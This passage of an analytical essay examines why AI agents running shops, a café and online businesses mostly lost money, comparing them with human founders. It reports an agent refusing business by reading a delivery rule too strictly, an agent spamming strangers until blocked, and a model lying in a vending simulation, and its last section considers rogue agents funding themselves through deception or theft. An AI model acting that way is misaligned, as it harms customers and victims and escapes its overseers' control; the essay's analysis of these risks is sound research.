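Barriers were probably not the main reason the ventures lost money. Bottleneck Labs' seven agents could get past CAPTCHAs and were free to email strangers, but they sold nothing. Andon Labs' ban on cold outreach therefore probably cost its fifteen businesses little revenue, unless their emails would have been much better than the Bottleneck agents' emails.

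The results of Neon and Fable also count against this explanation. According to Faisal, Neon got past more obstacles without help than Fable did, yet Neon made only one sale, while Fable made eleven. Barriers better explain Astra's result, because it would not accept terms of service, but Astra also chose to spend very little.

### Too little time, money or freedom

Lack of money was not the problem in most cases. The fifteen online businesses and Bottleneck Labs' seven agents finished with more than 80% of their total capital. Luna had spent about $13,000 of a $100,000 budget running the shop when a reporter visited, according to Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store*.

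Lack of time mattered more. Rescheck Desk needed about two more orders to cover its costs, excluding inference, and another week might have been enough to get them.

But the café did not do better with time, and after seven months Tuutti found that it made fewer than ten sales on most days. The business may also have been too small to make a profit even when it was popular. In its first two weeks, its best reported period, it took in 44,000 kronor. If its two baristas each worked 40 hours a week and cost 200 kronor an hour with payroll tax (an assumed figure), their pay for those two weeks came to 32,000 kronor, nearly three quarters of the takings. The remaining 12,000 had to cover rent, coffee, bread and electricity. Even with a perfect ordering system, a good manager would have needed to raise prices, attract more customers or open with one barista to close the gap between takings and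 costs.

### What people earn with little money and a few days

Official figures on new firms suggest how hard the task is. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics finds that about one in five new private-sector workplaces closes within a year and about half close within five years. These figures cover only workplaces with employees, and they measure survival, not profit. US tax rules also allow for a slow start, since the Internal Revenue Service normally presumes that an activity is a real business if it makes a profit in three years out of five.

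Given these figures, four months without a profit seem normal for a gift shop. But the figures can't show that Luna did as well as a typical owner, because most owners have to close when the money runs out, while Andon Labs can keep its shop and café open for research whatever they earn.

A better comparison would give people a small sum and see what they make of it. Suresh de Mel, David McKenzie and Christopher Woodruff did this in Sri Lanka, and published the results in *Returns to Capital in Microenterprises* (2008). They gave grants worth about $100 or $200 to randomly chosen owners of very small businesses and compared them with owners who got nothing. The extra capital earned roughly 5% a month, which is a very high return. At that rate $1,000 would earn

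$1,000 × 0.05 × 77 ÷ 730 ≈ $5

in 77 hours, since a month has about 730 hours. These owners already had customers and suppliers. A founder starting from nothing would first have to spend money on a website and advertisements, so a loss after three days would be normal even for a business that later did well.

People can sometimes earn money much faster, however. Tina Seelig, who teaches entrepreneurship at Stanford, describes a class exercise in *What I Wish I Knew When I Was 20* (2009). Fourteen teams of students each got an envelope containing $5. They could plan for as long as they liked between Wednesday and Sunday, but once they opened the envelope, they had only two hours to earn money. The average team made about $200. Some booked tables at busy restaurants and sold the reservations to people waiting in line, and others checked bicycle tires on campus. The top team made $650 by selling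 its three-minute class presentation slot to a company that wanted to recruit the students.

This suggests that it was possible to make a profit in three days. The teams that did best ignored the $5 and looked for something valuable they already had, such as their classmates' attention. An agent can sell attention too, as Mona did by selling a startup the right to name a pastry. But the students could walk up to people on a campus they knew. An online agent can't do that, and Andon Labs' ban on cold outreach might have ruled it out anyway. The students' profits also didn't account for their labor. If four students spent two hours each and valued their time at $20 an hour, $160 of the average $200 would be wages.

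The published results from Andon Labs and Bottleneck Labs include no group of people with the same money, time and rules as the agents, so the agents can be compared with humans only loosely. Losing a few hundred dollars in three days is ordinary for a new online business. But only one of the twenty-three agent businesses came near breaking even, and a resourceful group of people might have done better.

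### What the gap says about autonomy

Before most of these experiments took place, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that the easier a task is to measure with a benchmark, the less it resembles the complicated work that professionals do. On this view, a model can keep improving at tasks with a clear goal and a grader without getting much closer to running a business, where it has to choose the goal and find out whether it has succeeded. The fifteen online businesses are good evidence for this. Fable could do as well as a professional on two fifths of a set of freelance projects when someone else had found the client, but it lost money on all five of its own businesses.

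Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs reads the record much more optimistically. In June 2026 he estimated that AI could already run a vending business, and was two years from being able to run something like Walmart and five from health care. Lichtenberg reports that these timelines differ because of regulation and the unpredictability of the physical world, not intelligence. The office shop's improvement supports Petersson's general view. Its agent had sold metal cubes below cost, but within months it was having few loss-making weeks, though nobody had trained it to keep a shop.

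People did much of the improving, which is the best reply to Petersson. Anthropic's staff had to tell the agent to check costs before quoting a price, the kind of help Narayanan and Kapoor would expect to work. Their view also fits the online businesses better. These businesses lost money, although by Petersson's account they should have been among the easiest to run, since they had no coffee machines and few faced much regulation.

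Petersson could answer that people in companies need this kind of help too. A new shop manager gets a stock system, a price list and advice from the previous manager, and nobody takes this as a sign of poor judgement. It makes little sense to expect an agent to invent its own accounting software. He could add that rules and refusals hide some of what the models can do. For example, Astra turned away business because it read a delivery rule too strictly, and an owner could correct that with a sentence.

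That last argument is weaker than it looks. Clarifying the delivery rule would help Astra only if customers came, and Neon, which let much less stop it, lost more money than Astra. The argument about ordinary training is much stronger. It implies that the office shop made real progress towards useful AI managers, even if we learn little from it about what an agent would do if nobody wrote its procedures.

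Anthropic thinks agents are "on the cusp" of running businesses on their own, but that the gap between capable and completely robust is still wide. In The Indie Feed's *When AI Agents Run Businesses* (2026), Petersson says that agents can already run "sloppy" businesses, but that it is harder to create one that offers people something of value. He would count an AI-run business as real once Andon Labs wanted to run it for the money rather than for research. Neither the shop nor the café has met that standard.

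Anthropic could help settle the disagreement by putting a current model in charge of an office shop with the tools and instructions of March 2025 and customers as pushy as the first ones. If the agent checked costs before it quoted prices, without anyone telling it to, then models have learned to supply the missing procedures themselves. If it sold tungsten at a loss again, then most of the shop's improvement came from the people around it.

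### Whether lawful business is the right test of danger

Researchers worried about AI systems that gather resources without permission want to know whether such a system could pay for itself. Bottleneck Labs' agents cost about $5.60 an hour to run, or roughly $4,000 a month for one agent working continuously. Many small businesses clear that amount, so an agent would not have to be an outstanding entrepreneur to cover its costs. An agent running on a cheaper model would need to earn less.

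But an agent willing to deceive or steal would face different limits from a shopkeeper. It would not need a product people wanted, and it would not have to deliver anything or give refunds. It might not need money at all if it could use other people's computers without paying. Some forms of theft are also closer than shopkeeping to bounded tasks, because the agent can see at once whether an attempt on a computer system has worked. An agent may therefore be better at crime than its losses as a shopkeeper suggest.

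Such a system would usually get harder to run over time, unlike an honest shop, which gets easier to run as its reputation grows. Its victims would complain, banks could freeze or reverse payments, and companies would close its accounts. In a mild example from Bottleneck Labs' experiment, two email services blocked Quinn within three days, and Bottleneck Labs stopped the run when people wrote in about the spam. A dishonest operator would have kept going, but would have had to keep finding new accounts while more people looked for whoever was responsible.

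Dishonest models do not always earn more, even in a simulation. Distill Intelligence's *Latest Andon Labs News & Updates* reports that GPT-5.5 beat Claude Opus 4.7 in a version of the vending simulation where models compete, although Opus lied and GPT-5.5 did not. Opus 4.7 scored higher when each model ran its machine alone. This is one pairing in a simulated market, so it is weak evidence about fraud against real people.

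The experiments represent some dangers better than others. In nearly all of them, people opened the bank accounts and proved who they were. A criminal using an agent could do the same, so for that case the agents got roughly the right amount of help. But the danger then depends on how much work the agent saves the criminal, which a profit-and-loss account doesn't measure. An AI system acting against everyone's wishes would have no such helper unless it deceived or paid someone. For that case, the experiments give the agent too much help with accounts but restrict its methods too much, and nobody knows which error is larger.
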